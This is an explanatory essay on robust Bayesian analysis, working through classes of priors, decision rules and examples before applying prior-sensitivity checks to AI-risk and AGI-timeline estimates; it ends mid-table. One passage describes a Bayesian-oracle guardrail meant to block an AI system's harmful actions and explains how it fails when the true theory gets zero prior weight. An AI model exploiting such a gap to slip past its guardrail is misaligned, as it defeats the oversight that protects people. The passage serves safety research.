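# Robust Bayesian analysis and how far conclusions about AI risk depend on the prior

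## Why an analyst checks a class of priors instead of one

An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution over the possible answers, called a prior, and updates it on evidence using Bayes' rule. A robust Bayesian analysis repeats the calculation from many priors and reports how much the answer changes, because the analyst cannot fully justify choosing any one of them. James Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the subject as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". The check matters most where evidence is thin and informed people start with very different priors, as they do about the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence.

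### One warning, two priors

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a metal casting has a hidden crack. One gives it a 1% chance and the other 20%. These are their priors: the probabilities they hold before they take the evidence in question into account. They run an ultrasound test, and it produces a warning. Such a test produces warnings for 50% of cracked castings and 10% of sound ones. Those two figures are the likelihoods, meaning the probability of the observed evidence under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into a posterior, the probability each engineer should hold after the warning. With H for "cracked" and E for the warning:

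P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

This is 0.005 ÷ 0.104, or about 5%, for the first engineer and 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 56%, for the second. The calculation is easier with odds, because it takes only one multiplication. The warning is five times as likely if the casting is cracked as if it isn't, so odds of 1 to 99 become 5 to 99, and odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 4.

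A better test might give a warning for 50% of cracked castings and only 0.05% of sound ones. A warning is then 1,000 times as likely from a cracked casting as from a sound one. After a warning, the two engineers' posteriors are about 91% and 99.6%, so both now scrap the casting.

When evidence is weak, the prior largely settles the answer. The engineers began 19 percentage points apart, and the cheap test left them 51 points apart, though both had reasoned perfectly. Even the good test did not remove their disagreement. The second engineer's odds started about 25 times as high as the first's, and they stay 25 times as high whatever the test shows, because both engineers multiply their odds by the same number. The good test narrowed the gap in probability only because it pushed both probabilities towards 100%. If the decision depended on the remaining chance that the casting is sound, the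 difference between 9% and 0.4% could still matter a great deal.

### Berger's standard and the idea behind it

In 1986 Berger stated the robust Bayesian position that an answer is good only if it would come out about the same "for any reasonable sampling model and prior distribution". *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) took this passage as a starting point. The sampling model is the assumed process that generates the data, and it supplies the likelihood. An answer of "between 5% and 56%" falls far short of Berger's standard, but "above 90%" meets it if the question is whether to scrap the casting.

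An analyst cannot try every reasonable prior one at a time, so they choose a class of priors, written Γ, to represent them. The range is the gap between the lowest and highest answers as the prior varies over the class. Bose writes in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors* that if the range is small, one has robustness. In this field, "small" has to mean too small to change the conclusion or the decision. This result applies only to the data set analyzed because, as Lavine points out, the same class can produce a narrow range with some data and a wide one with other data. An analyst who finds a prior harmless for one data set therefore cannot assume it is harmless for another.

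According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the mathematician I. J. Good held well before Berger that people make judgements of inequality (this is likelier than that), so most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval. Such judgements determine a class of priors, but not which prior in the class is right. *Robust Bayesian Analysis with Epsilon-Contaminated Classes (Unimodal)*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, argues that an expert can realistically supply only a class of plausible priors. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) built their class by taking the prior an expert supplied and allowing for a stated amount of error in it.

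Berger's standard covers both the sampling model and the prior, yet most of this work varies only the prior. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, defends this practice by saying that statisticians see the prior as the weakest link. Pericchi also concedes that imprecision in the sampling model is typically more important, but leaves it to other statistical tools. This concession matters a great deal when the likelihood is itself a guess.

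### Two ways to read a set of priors

People who run the same calculation over a set of priors can mean different things by it. Pericchi distinguishes a class of reasonable priors from a reasonable class of priors.

On the sensitivity-analysis reading, every member of the class is a prior that a sensible person could hold. The analyst has to be ready to defend each one, and a critic who finds an absurd member has found a fault. This is Berger's approach. It sits comfortably with the view that one correct prior exists and that the analyst has failed to locate it. Good's name is attached to a version of that view, the "black box", in which a precise distribution sits inside a person's head and introspection gives only partial access to it. (Whether Good meant this literally is unclear.)

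On the collective reading, only the whole set of priors represents what someone believes. In Pericchi's example, the unknown quantity is a position on a line, and for every point on the line the class contains a prior that peaks there and falls away on both sides. Anyone who held just one of these priors would be claiming to know roughly where the quantity lies. The class as a whole favours no position, as a model of ignorance should, and it can still give useful posteriors.

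This second view comes mainly from the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book popularized the term "imprecise probability." Levi argued that a person can see their own beliefs with complete clarity and still decline to name a single probability, because the evidence does not support one and their beliefs contain no hidden number to find.

The standard tool is the credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. If the set contains every prior probability of a crack from 1% to 20%, then after the cheap test's warning the lower probability of a crack is 4.8% and the upper is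 55.6%. The analyst finds these by applying Bayes' rule to each member, though here the two extremes are enough because a higher prior always gives a higher posterior. The upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite, so the probability that the casting is sound is between 44.4% and 95.2%.

A convex class of priors includes every average of its members, which can introduce correlations that no member has. Levi wanted the averages included because each is a possible way of settling a conflict between two members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) works through an example in which one member gives events X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both treat the events as independent. Their even average gives each event a probability of 1/2 and gives both together 5/18. Independence would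 require 1/4, so the average treats X and Y as correlated. An analyst who is sure that two events are independent should check the averages before including them.

### What to do when the range is wide

The obvious remedy is more evidence, and the odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how much is needed. For a person who starts at 1% to reach 95%, the evidence must be 19 × 99 = 1,881 times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Five independent warnings from the cheap test would be enough, because each is five times likelier if the hypothesis is true, and 5⁵ is 3,125.

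Checking a class of priors is useless if the class is too wide. A range is vacuous if it runs from 0 to 1. If the prior range for a hypothesis is vacuous, the posterior range is too, unless the evidence is conclusive. This is because dividing any posterior odds by the likelihood ratio gives prior odds that the class already contains. Walley accepted this result, saying that vacuous conclusions are what a vacuous prior justifies. Nearly vacuous priors can still give reasonable posteriors.

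Evidence can even widen the range of probabilities whichever way it comes out. In a puzzle due to the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about a claim X, so your probability for it ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether X is true writes whichever is true of "X" and "not X" on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. Before the toss, your probability for heads is exactly one half. The coin lands with "X" showing, which means it landed heads if and only if X is true, so your probability for heads now also ranges from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not X" had come up. This effect is called dilation. It is odd, but each prior in the set has been updated correctly, and the range widens because the coin is linked to a claim you know nothing about.

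Another remedy is to narrow the class. This is legitimate if the analyst's reason would have held before anyone saw the answer, as a base rate or a physical limit would. Dropping priors because they undermine the conclusion defeats the purpose of the check. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed ranking the distributions by reliability and keeping those above a threshold.

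Sometimes a decision is due and no more evidence is available. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for this situation, including a worst-case rule and maximality. Under the worst-case rule, called Γ-minimax (or Γ-maximin when the analyst counts gains instead of losses), the analyst chooses the option whose worst expected result over the class is best. Under maximality, the analyst rejects an option only if some other option has higher expected value under every distribution in the class.

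A coin's probability of heads, p, is between 0.28 and 0.70. One option pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. The other pays 2.35 for certain.

- **Worst-case rule.** The gamble has an expected value of 4p, which is 1.12 at worst. The sure payment is 2.35 at worst, so take the sure payment.
- **Maximality.** The gamble is better whenever p is above 0.5875 and worse whenever p is below it. Both cases lie inside the set, so neither option is out.

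Maximality can thus leave a person free to choose either option. The worst-case rule nearly always gives an answer, but that answer can be an option that is not the best under any distribution in the set. Troffaes's full example has six options, including one that pays 4 on tails and another that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The sure 2.35 still has the best worst case, yet for every value of p in the set, some other option has an expected value of at least 2.40. When learning shrinks the set, maximality leaves the same options or fewer, while the worst-case rule usually gives a single choice even in total ignorance.

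### Agents that plan for the worst case

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) implements a version of the worst-case rule in software. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. The paper's agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them, keeps an unweighted set of possibilities where it has none, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expectation. Given a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as it should.

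In one test, the infra-Bayesian agent chose between two slot-machine arms whose payout probabilities were unknown and could shift, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. It always pulled the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents certain that the probabilities lay at one corner of the allowed region. This shows little, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm, as the researchers acknowledge. They also ran Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to choose. The agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the whole set-up in advance and had nothing to learn.

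The most informative test had a trap in it. One arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds the better-paying arm also carried a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put no probability on being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a prior for it. Regret is the expected reward an agent gives up compared with the best policy for the true world. These are the results for agents that always took the arm they currently rated higher:

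| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

A Bayesian with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in dangerous worlds and far better in safe ones. The worst-case rule gave an advantage only over a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior. In safe worlds the infra-Bayesian agent lost 0.4 for each pull of the weaker arm, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls. It was guarding against a trap that was almost never there. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how likely traps are, which the agent does not estimate. These results come from toy problems with a handful of hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues leave larger problems open.

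### Should a rational agent hold one probability?

Many Bayesians think an analyst doesn't need a class of priors. They say someone unsure which prior is right should assign each one a probability and average them. An engineer who gives equal weight to 1% and 20% has a prior of 10.5%, and a posterior of 37% after the cheap test's warning. Similarly, someone who doesn't know a coin's bias can hold a distribution over the bias and update it after each toss. On this view, the range helps show which inputs deserve more thought, but a person who has finished thinking holds one number and maximises expected value.

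The philosopher Adam Elga added an argument from betting. Someone offers you two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one after the other. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a profit of 5. A person with any single probability for heads will accept at least one of them. A person whose probability runs from 0 to 1 may, under maximality, turn down both and miss the guaranteed profit. Elga first claimed that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid this, then withdrew the claim after others produced one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think a rule may reasonably permit refusing both. One practical risk is that someone who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately will refuse both, even though applying it to the pair would lead them to accept.

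A famous pattern of choices supports using a set of priors. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the opposite. Applying the worst-case rule to a set of priors gives exactly these choices. A committed Bayesian can answer that many people are making a mistake, perhaps because they suspect the bet is rigged. The example shows that a set of priors can produce choices that an average over them cannot, but it doesn't show that rationality requires using a set.

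Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions with far-reaching consequences, has made a fuller case for what he calls indeterminate beliefs. Each distribution in the set represents one way of weighing the considerations. A person who has no grounds for preferring one weighing to another also has no grounds for choosing the weights needed to average the distributions. Equal weights do not help, because what counts as equal depends on how the problem is described. For example, if a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, spreading belief evenly over side length gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is under half a metre, while spreading it evenly over face area gives a 1/4 chance. DiGiovanni grants that a person under pressure can always produce a best guess, but denies that this makes the guess their belief. He thinks they should choose on other grounds when the expected consequences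 do not settle the decision.

DiGiovanni's critics reply that the bounds of the set are arbitrary too. He gives the example of a probability of 0.45 to 0.65 that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk, and he raises the question of why the range should not be 0.42 to 0.66. If a hunch is too weak to justify one number, it is hard to see how it could justify two. Critics also ask how much justification a probability needs to be included in the set, since any standard for that looks like another hunch. DiGiovanni answers by distinguishing two kinds of arbitrariness. He argues that putting sharp bounds on a vague belief is a defect of the notation, whereas picking one number within them adds an opinion that the evidence did not supply. That distinction seems right, but it does not settle where to put the bounds, and under maximality the bounds can determine which options are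 ruled out.

An analyst can avoid part of this difficulty by finding the prior at which the conclusion changes, instead of defending the ends of the range. After the cheap test gives a warning, the probability of a crack exceeds 1/2 only if the prior was above 1/6. The engineers can then argue about whether the true figure is above or below 1/6, which is much easier than arguing about whether the class should stop at 20% or 22%.

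## Choosing the class and computing the range

Finding the prior at which a conclusion changes is easy when the prior is one number, as it was for the casting. When the unknown is a quantity such as a failure rate, the prior is a curve over all its possible values, and that curve can take infinitely many shapes. The analyst has to decide which curves belong in the class and then find the highest and lowest answers they produce.

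### Five kinds of class

According to Pericchi, Berger wanted a class of priors to be easy to elicit from an expert, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty about the prior, and extensible to problems with many unknowns. These aims conflict, and each common kind of class falls short on at least one of them.

| Class | What the analyst supplies | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
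| Parametric | A family of curves and limits on its settings, such as bell curves centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 to 8 | All members have much the same shape, so the class may be too narrow |
| ε-contamination | A base prior, the share ε of it that may be wrong, and the kinds of error to allow | With no limit on the errors, the class includes absurd spikes at single values |
| Quantile | Limits on the probability of each of several intervals | Very wild curves can meet the limits, especially with many unknowns |
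| Density-ratio | A lower and an upper curve that the prior must lie between | Few people can say where the two curves should go |
| Mixture | A set of component curves and the permitted ways of weighting them | Extreme components can make the range useless |

Quantile classes are the most natural to elicit, because an expert can usually answer a question like "how likely is a failure rate below 1 in 1,000?" Density-ratio classes are convenient to compute with. Mixture classes are smooth, which helps when there are many unknowns. Pericchi thinks parametric classes are good enough unless the basic assumptions fail in an unexpected way.

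An ε-contamination class contains every prior of the form π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where π₀ is the base prior and q is the contamination. If ε is 0.1, each prior in the class gives 90% of the weight to π₀ and 10% to some allowed choice of q. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) points out that when the unknown has finitely many possible values and q can be any distribution, every prior in the class is a weighted average of extreme priors, each of which puts all the contamination on one value. For an unknown with ten possible values, the analyst can therefore find the range by checking ten priors.

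### The range for a contaminated prior

With arbitrary contaminations there is an exact formula even when the unknown is continuous. Let A be the hypothesis of interest, m the probability of the data under the base prior, and p the posterior probability of A under the base prior. Let S be the largest likelihood of any value inside A, and T the largest outside it. Then:

Highest posterior of A = [(1 − ε)mp + εS] ÷ [(1 − ε)m + εS]

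Lowest posterior of A = (1 − ε)mp ÷ [(1 − ε)m + εT]

Peter Huber published these bounds in 1973, and Al-Labadi and Evans prove them in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015). The posterior of A is the share of the data's total probability that comes from values inside A. The base prior contributes (1 − ε)mp from inside A and (1 − ε)m overall. The posterior is highest when all the contamination is on the value inside A that makes the data most likely, which adds εS to both amounts. It is lowest when all the contamination is on the value outside A that makes the data most likely, which adds εT only to the total.

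Suppose a system passes 500 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is θ, the chance of this is (1 − θ)⁵⁰⁰. The base prior is uniform from 0 to 1, ε is 0.1, and A is "the failure rate is above 1%". The inputs are:

- m = 1/501, or about 0.0020
- p = 0.99⁵⁰¹, or about 0.0065
- S = 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, for a failure rate just above 1%
- T = 1, for a failure rate of zero

The base answer is 0.65%, and the range runs from about 0.01% to 27%. The upper end is so high because the uniform prior fits the data badly. Most of its weight is on failure rates that would almost certainly produce a failure in 500 tests, so the probability of a clean run under this prior is only 0.2%. With a failure rate of 1%, the probability is 0.66%. The tenth of the prior placed at 1% therefore grows to more than a quarter of the posterior.

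If the rule is to accept the system when the chance of A is below 5%, the conclusion is not robust. It would be robust if ε were below about 1.4%, so the main question is whether the base prior could be wrong by more than that. More clean tests would also make it robust. The upper bound falls to about 0.5% after 1,000 clean tests and below one in a million after 2,000, because S shrinks about 150-fold with every 500 tests, while m only halves each time the number of tests doubles.

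The prior that produces the 27% has a spike just above 1%, which few people would defend. Berger and Berliner therefore also studied contaminations that keep the whole prior single-peaked, and Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, derived the ranges for contaminations that themselves have one peak. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, shows with an example how much such limits help. An instrument measures an unknown quantity with an error variance of 1, the base prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 2, and ε is 0.1. The analyst computes the usual 95% interval from the base prior and asks how far the interval's probability could move. The middle column below comes from the bounds above, and the right-hand column is Sivaganesan's.

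| Measurement | Any contamination | Prior keeps a single peak at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.945 to 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.97 | 0.861 to 0.963 |

Restricting the class to priors with a single peak requires a good reason. A single peak makes sense for a measurement error, but less sense for software that either works or contains one serious bug, where a sensible prior could well have two peaks.

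### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

A safety assessor often cares about only one end of the range. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few beliefs they can justify, then finds whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the worst answer. The assessor applies the worst-case rule by accepting the system if even that answer is good enough.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much extra testing this caution can require. Suppose the software must have at least a 99.01% chance of handling its next 46 demands without failing. An assessor with a uniform prior on the failure rate needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. Suppose instead that the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in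 a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits those probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 demands without a failure. The smooth shape of the uniform prior, for which the assessor may have no evidence, therefore reduces the requirement by about 42,000 demands. If the software fails once, the totals are 9,229 under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst one.

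With no failures, the worst prior puts 99.99% of its weight on a single failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. A much higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the long run without failures, and a much lower one would carry little risk of a failure in the next 46 demands. No assessor holds this prior or needs to, because Salako and Muhammad treat the few stated probabilities as the assessor's actual beliefs and the worst prior as a cautious reading of them. They also stress that no prior is conservative in general, because the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another.

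### The ECMO trial and its 84 priors

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. In the first stage of a trial on newborns with severe lung disease, all nine babies on ECMO survived, compared with six of the ten on conventional treatment. Was this enough evidence to stop assigning babies to treatments at random?

Kass and Greenhouse (1989), in *Comment*, tried 84 priors. They combined six curves for the size of ECMO's advantage with seven for the general chance of survival, and applied the survival curve in two ways. Under the priors they report in detail, the posterior probability that ECMO was better ran from 91% to 99%. They also considered a pessimist who began 75% sure that ECMO was worse. In the least favourable case, the pessimist ended up 67% sure that it was better. They called the evidence "by no means overwhelming" but thought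 it probably sufficient to stop randomizing.

The same data and priors gave a much less stable answer about whether the two treatments were exactly equal. Depending on the prior, the evidence ranged from nearly 16 to 1 against equality to about 2 to 1 in favour of it. The prior that most favoured equality also gave a 96% probability that ECMO was better. It spread its weight over enormous effects that the data did not support, so "some difference" explained the data less well than "no difference", but this hardly affected the conclusion about which treatment was better. An analyst therefore has to check the range for the specific question that the decision depends on.

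All 84 priors also treated ECMO's advantage as independent of the general chance of survival, so trying them all could not show what effect a link between the two would have. *Bayesian inference with specified prior marginals* followed up the case by fixing the curve for each unknown and leaving the link between them open. Such a link can matter a lot. If two pumps each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% if they are independent, but could be anything from 0% to 10% if nobody knows how they are linked. An analyst who varies each pump's figure a little and always multiplies will get a narrow range around 1%, and nothing in the output will show that the range depends on assuming independence. The analyst has to identify what all the priors in the class assume and then build a class without that assumption.

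Kadane, Moreno and colleagues report in *Applying Non-parametric Robust Bayesian Analysis to Non-Opinionated Judicial Neutrality* that Greenhouse and Wasserman reanalysed the ECMO decision in 1995 with arbitrary ε-contaminations. Greenhouse and Wasserman found that a cancer trial had been right to stop but that the ECMO decision was "more equivocal". The ECMO decision was robust against the sceptics Kass and Greenhouse had imagined, but this is weaker than robustness against every small error in the prior.

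### Ranges that do not respond to evidence

A class of priors can be small enough to avoid a vacuous range and still have a bound that no ordinary data will move. Kadane and colleagues wanted priors that a neutral judge could hold in a lawsuit over whether a company had fired employees over 40 at unusual rates. The natural class contains every prior that is symmetric around "no difference" and peaks there. But unless the firings were as lopsided as possible, this class always contains priors that leave the probability of discrimination at 1/2.

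A prior that mixes two flat curves shows why. One curve covers only effects too small to matter, so the evidence cannot favour either side. The other extends to effects so large that only the most lopsided outcomes are likely. Any ordinary outcome counts heavily against the wide curve, so nearly all the weight moves to the narrow one, which stays at 50–50. Kadane and colleagues solved the problem by requiring every prior to give each possible outcome at least some minimum probability. The ranges then became informative, and the exact minimum made little difference as long as it was small.

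Conservative Bayesian inference has a similar weakness. Suppose an assessor states only the probability that the failure rate is below some cutoff, and the software then fails once. The worst prior puts all the probability below the cutoff at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and all the probability above it at a rate close to 1. The guaranteed chance of future success is then zero, however many tests the software has passed. Salako and Muhammad note that the assessor needs at least one more cutoff, with good evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

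A quick way to detect this fault is to rerun the analysis with invented data that point strongly in one direction. If a bound does not move, it comes from the class of priors.

### Surprising data and widening ranges

In Sivaganesan's example, the range was far wider for a measurement of 3 than for a measurement of 1, as it should be, because 3 is surprising under the base prior. Al-Labadi and Evans show that the inferences they study are robust when the prior and the data agree but may not be when they conflict.

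Some classes hide the conflict. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, explain how this happens with a common family of priors for success rates. Each prior has a mean and a strength, and the strength works like a number of imaginary past trials. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the observed success rate, weighted by the numbers of imaginary and real trials. Suppose an expert expects a success rate of 70% to 80%, and ten trials follow:

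| Class | Range after 8 successes | Range after 0 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Strength fixed at 10 | 75% to 80% | 35% to 40% |
| Strength from 2 to 10 | 75% to 80% | 12% to 40% |

If all the priors in the class have the same fixed strength, a result that contradicts the expert gives a range just as narrow as one that agrees. Letting the strength vary widens the range when the result and the expert disagree. An analyst who uses a parametric class should therefore vary the strength of the priors as well as their central estimates.

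Evidence can also widen a range that started out narrow. Before any tests, the contaminated uniform prior gives a probability of 89% to 99% that the failure rate is above 1%. After 500 clean tests, the range widens from 10 points to 27, but after 1,000 it is less than half a point wide. This widening is temporary, unlike the dilation in the coin puzzle, which happens whichever result comes up. The analyst can tell the two apart by computing the range for every possible result before running the test.

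### Brittleness and the replies to it

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, proved a result that seems to threaten the whole method. When observations have finite precision, a model can match the true source of the data in any finite number of features, or come as close to it as you like by standard measures of distance, and still make the largest possible prediction error after any number of observations.

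Owhadi and Scovel, in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, explain that a class with a finite number of adjustable settings is robust given enough data, but a class that fixes only a finite number of features generally isn't. Someone can search for the worst prior after seeing the data. They can alter most of the models so that each gives almost no probability to a tiny region around the observed values, and leave alone only those that imply an extreme answer. The region is so small that no model changes much, but the unaltered models then receive nearly all the posterior weight.

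In the discussion under Owhadi and Scovel's article, David Rohde suggested dividing the possible values into a few coarse cells. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this restores robustness if the cells are coarse enough, but said it limits how closely the analysis can approach the truth. Christian Hennig questioned a related result, in which removing a small amount of prior weight around the true value stops the posterior from ever reaching it. He asked why anyone should worry about silly-looking priors that a Bayesian can simply avoid. Owhadi and Scovel conceded that a prior that puts some weight near every value is robust if the possible values are bounded and the model is correct, but said that even a smooth and sensible prior may not be robust if the model is wrong.

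They also found that limiting how improbable the data may be makes the answer robust, but that a strict limit makes learning impossible. Kadane and colleagues used such a limit with a single unknown and still learned plenty, so the conflict between robustness and learning need not be serious in small problems. Brittleness seems a good reason to distrust complicated models with loosely specified priors, but not to give up on checking a failure rate.

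### Truths with no prior weight

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the data. If every prior in a class assigns zero probability to the true hypothesis, the range can be very narrow and entirely wrong. Arbitrary contaminations help only partly, because they can put weight on any value inside the model but not on possibilities the model leaves out.

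Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) state this condition explicitly in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They want a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action when the probability of harm might be too high. The guardrail holds a list of theories about the world, each with a posterior probability and a prediction of harm, and picks the theory with the largest product of the two. Once there are enough independent observations, the harm this cautious theory predicts is an upper bound on the harm the true theory predicts. By then the true theory has the highest posterior on the list, and its product is no larger than the cautious theory's, so its prediction of harm can't be larger either.

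The argument works only if the true theory starts with more than zero weight. If it starts at zero, its product is always zero, and the comparison places no limit on the harm that the true theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior will then settle on whichever listed theories are statistically closest to the truth. A theory can fit past observations closely and still be wrong about a harm that has not yet happened.

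## Testing whether an estimate of AI risk depends on the prior

An assessor of ordinary software can run hundreds of tests. Nobody can do the same for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so the prior carries much more of the weight. A check of such an estimate has six steps:

1. Fix the event and the date. "Catastrophe" can mean that everyone dies or that people permanently lose control, and the two may have very different probabilities.
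2. Separate the prior from the evidence. A forecast made in 2026 already reflects what its author knows about recent AI systems. An analyst who uses it as a prior and then updates on those systems counts them twice.
3. Choose the class of priors, and write down a reason for each limit before computing anything.
4. Compute the range.
5. Find the input that drives the range. Vary the inputs one at a time and then together, because two changes can do more jointly than either does alone.
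6. Compare the range with the level of risk at which the decision changes.

### Davidson's forecast of artificial general intelligence

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. The forecast is a good practice case because Davidson laid out every input, although it is now dated and concerns the arrival of a technology rather than a catastrophe.

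He separated the prior from the evidence by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year, this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that AGI has not arrived.

Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the first year succeeds. A second input, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With one virtual success, the chance that the next year succeeds after n failures is 1 ÷ (1/f + n). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. Multiplying together the chances of failure in each of the next 16 years, and subtracting the result from 1, gives:

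Chance of AGI by 2036 = 16 ÷ (1/f + 79)

A uniform prior on the yearly chance of success sets f to 1/2 and gives an answer of 20%. Davidson rejected that prior because it implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. He preferred values of f from 1/1000 to 1/100, which give 1.5% to 8.9%. His central value of 1/300 gives 4.2%.

Davidson took the limits from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that supply a base rate. Technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build suggested a value above 1/3000 and perhaps as high as 1/50. Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 notable conjectures a year, which suggested a value in between. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

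With f held at 1/300, two of the other inputs have little effect. Halving the number of virtual successes lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%, and counting trials from 2000 raises it to 4.8%. The definition of a trial matters more. Defining trials by researchers' work instead of calendar years gives a central estimate of 8%, and defining them by computing power gives 15%, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly before 2036. Combining a high f, a late start date and trials defined by computing power gives 28%. Davidson weighted the versions by intuition and reported an overall central estimate of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

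Davidson varied his inputs by hand, but an ε-contamination class is easy to add. If 10% of the weight in the prior with f = 1/300 can be moved to any other distribution, the estimate ranges only from 3.7% to 5.1%. The range is narrow because 64 failures were already likely under this prior, so no other distribution can fit the record much better. An ε of about one half is needed to produce a range as wide as the one Davidson got by varying f. People who disagree about AGI mostly doubt that the central prior is anywhere near right, so a small ε does not cover their disagreement.

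### What the years since 2021 have done to such priors

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AGI is, and most of what has happened since is evidence of that kind. In his framework, another year without AGI can only lower the yearly chance of achieving it. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10 ÷ (1/f + 79). To raise each person's estimate to 50%, the omitted evidence must be more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't, by the factor in the last column below.

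| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, from 2020 | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2026 | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 107 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 37 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 17 |
| 1/2 | 20% | 12% | 7 |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects forecasts of the arrival of "transformative" AI, which would outperform people at every economically valuable task. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026, but a survey of AI researchers published in 2024 gave 2047.

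Someone who began at 1/300 and now shares the Metaculus view must think the evidence favours AGI by 2036 by at least 37 to 1. Evidence of 37 to 1 would take a person who began at 1/1000 to 26%, and one who began at 1/100 to 69%. At 1,000 to 1 they would reach 90% and 98%, and the prior would hardly matter for most purposes. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that a large ratio is easy to defend, but analysts can't calculate it from a test record, as they could for the ultrasound warning. They have to judge how likely the same advances would have been if AGI were still decades away, so the likelihood is a guess, as the prior is.

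### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked in 2023 for a prior on the catastrophe itself. Different reference classes, and different ways of combining them, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These are the weighted averages for the main classes over 50 years:

| Reference class | Chance of extinction |
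|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% |
| Harm from AI systems to date, extrapolated | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions of the past | 3.9% |
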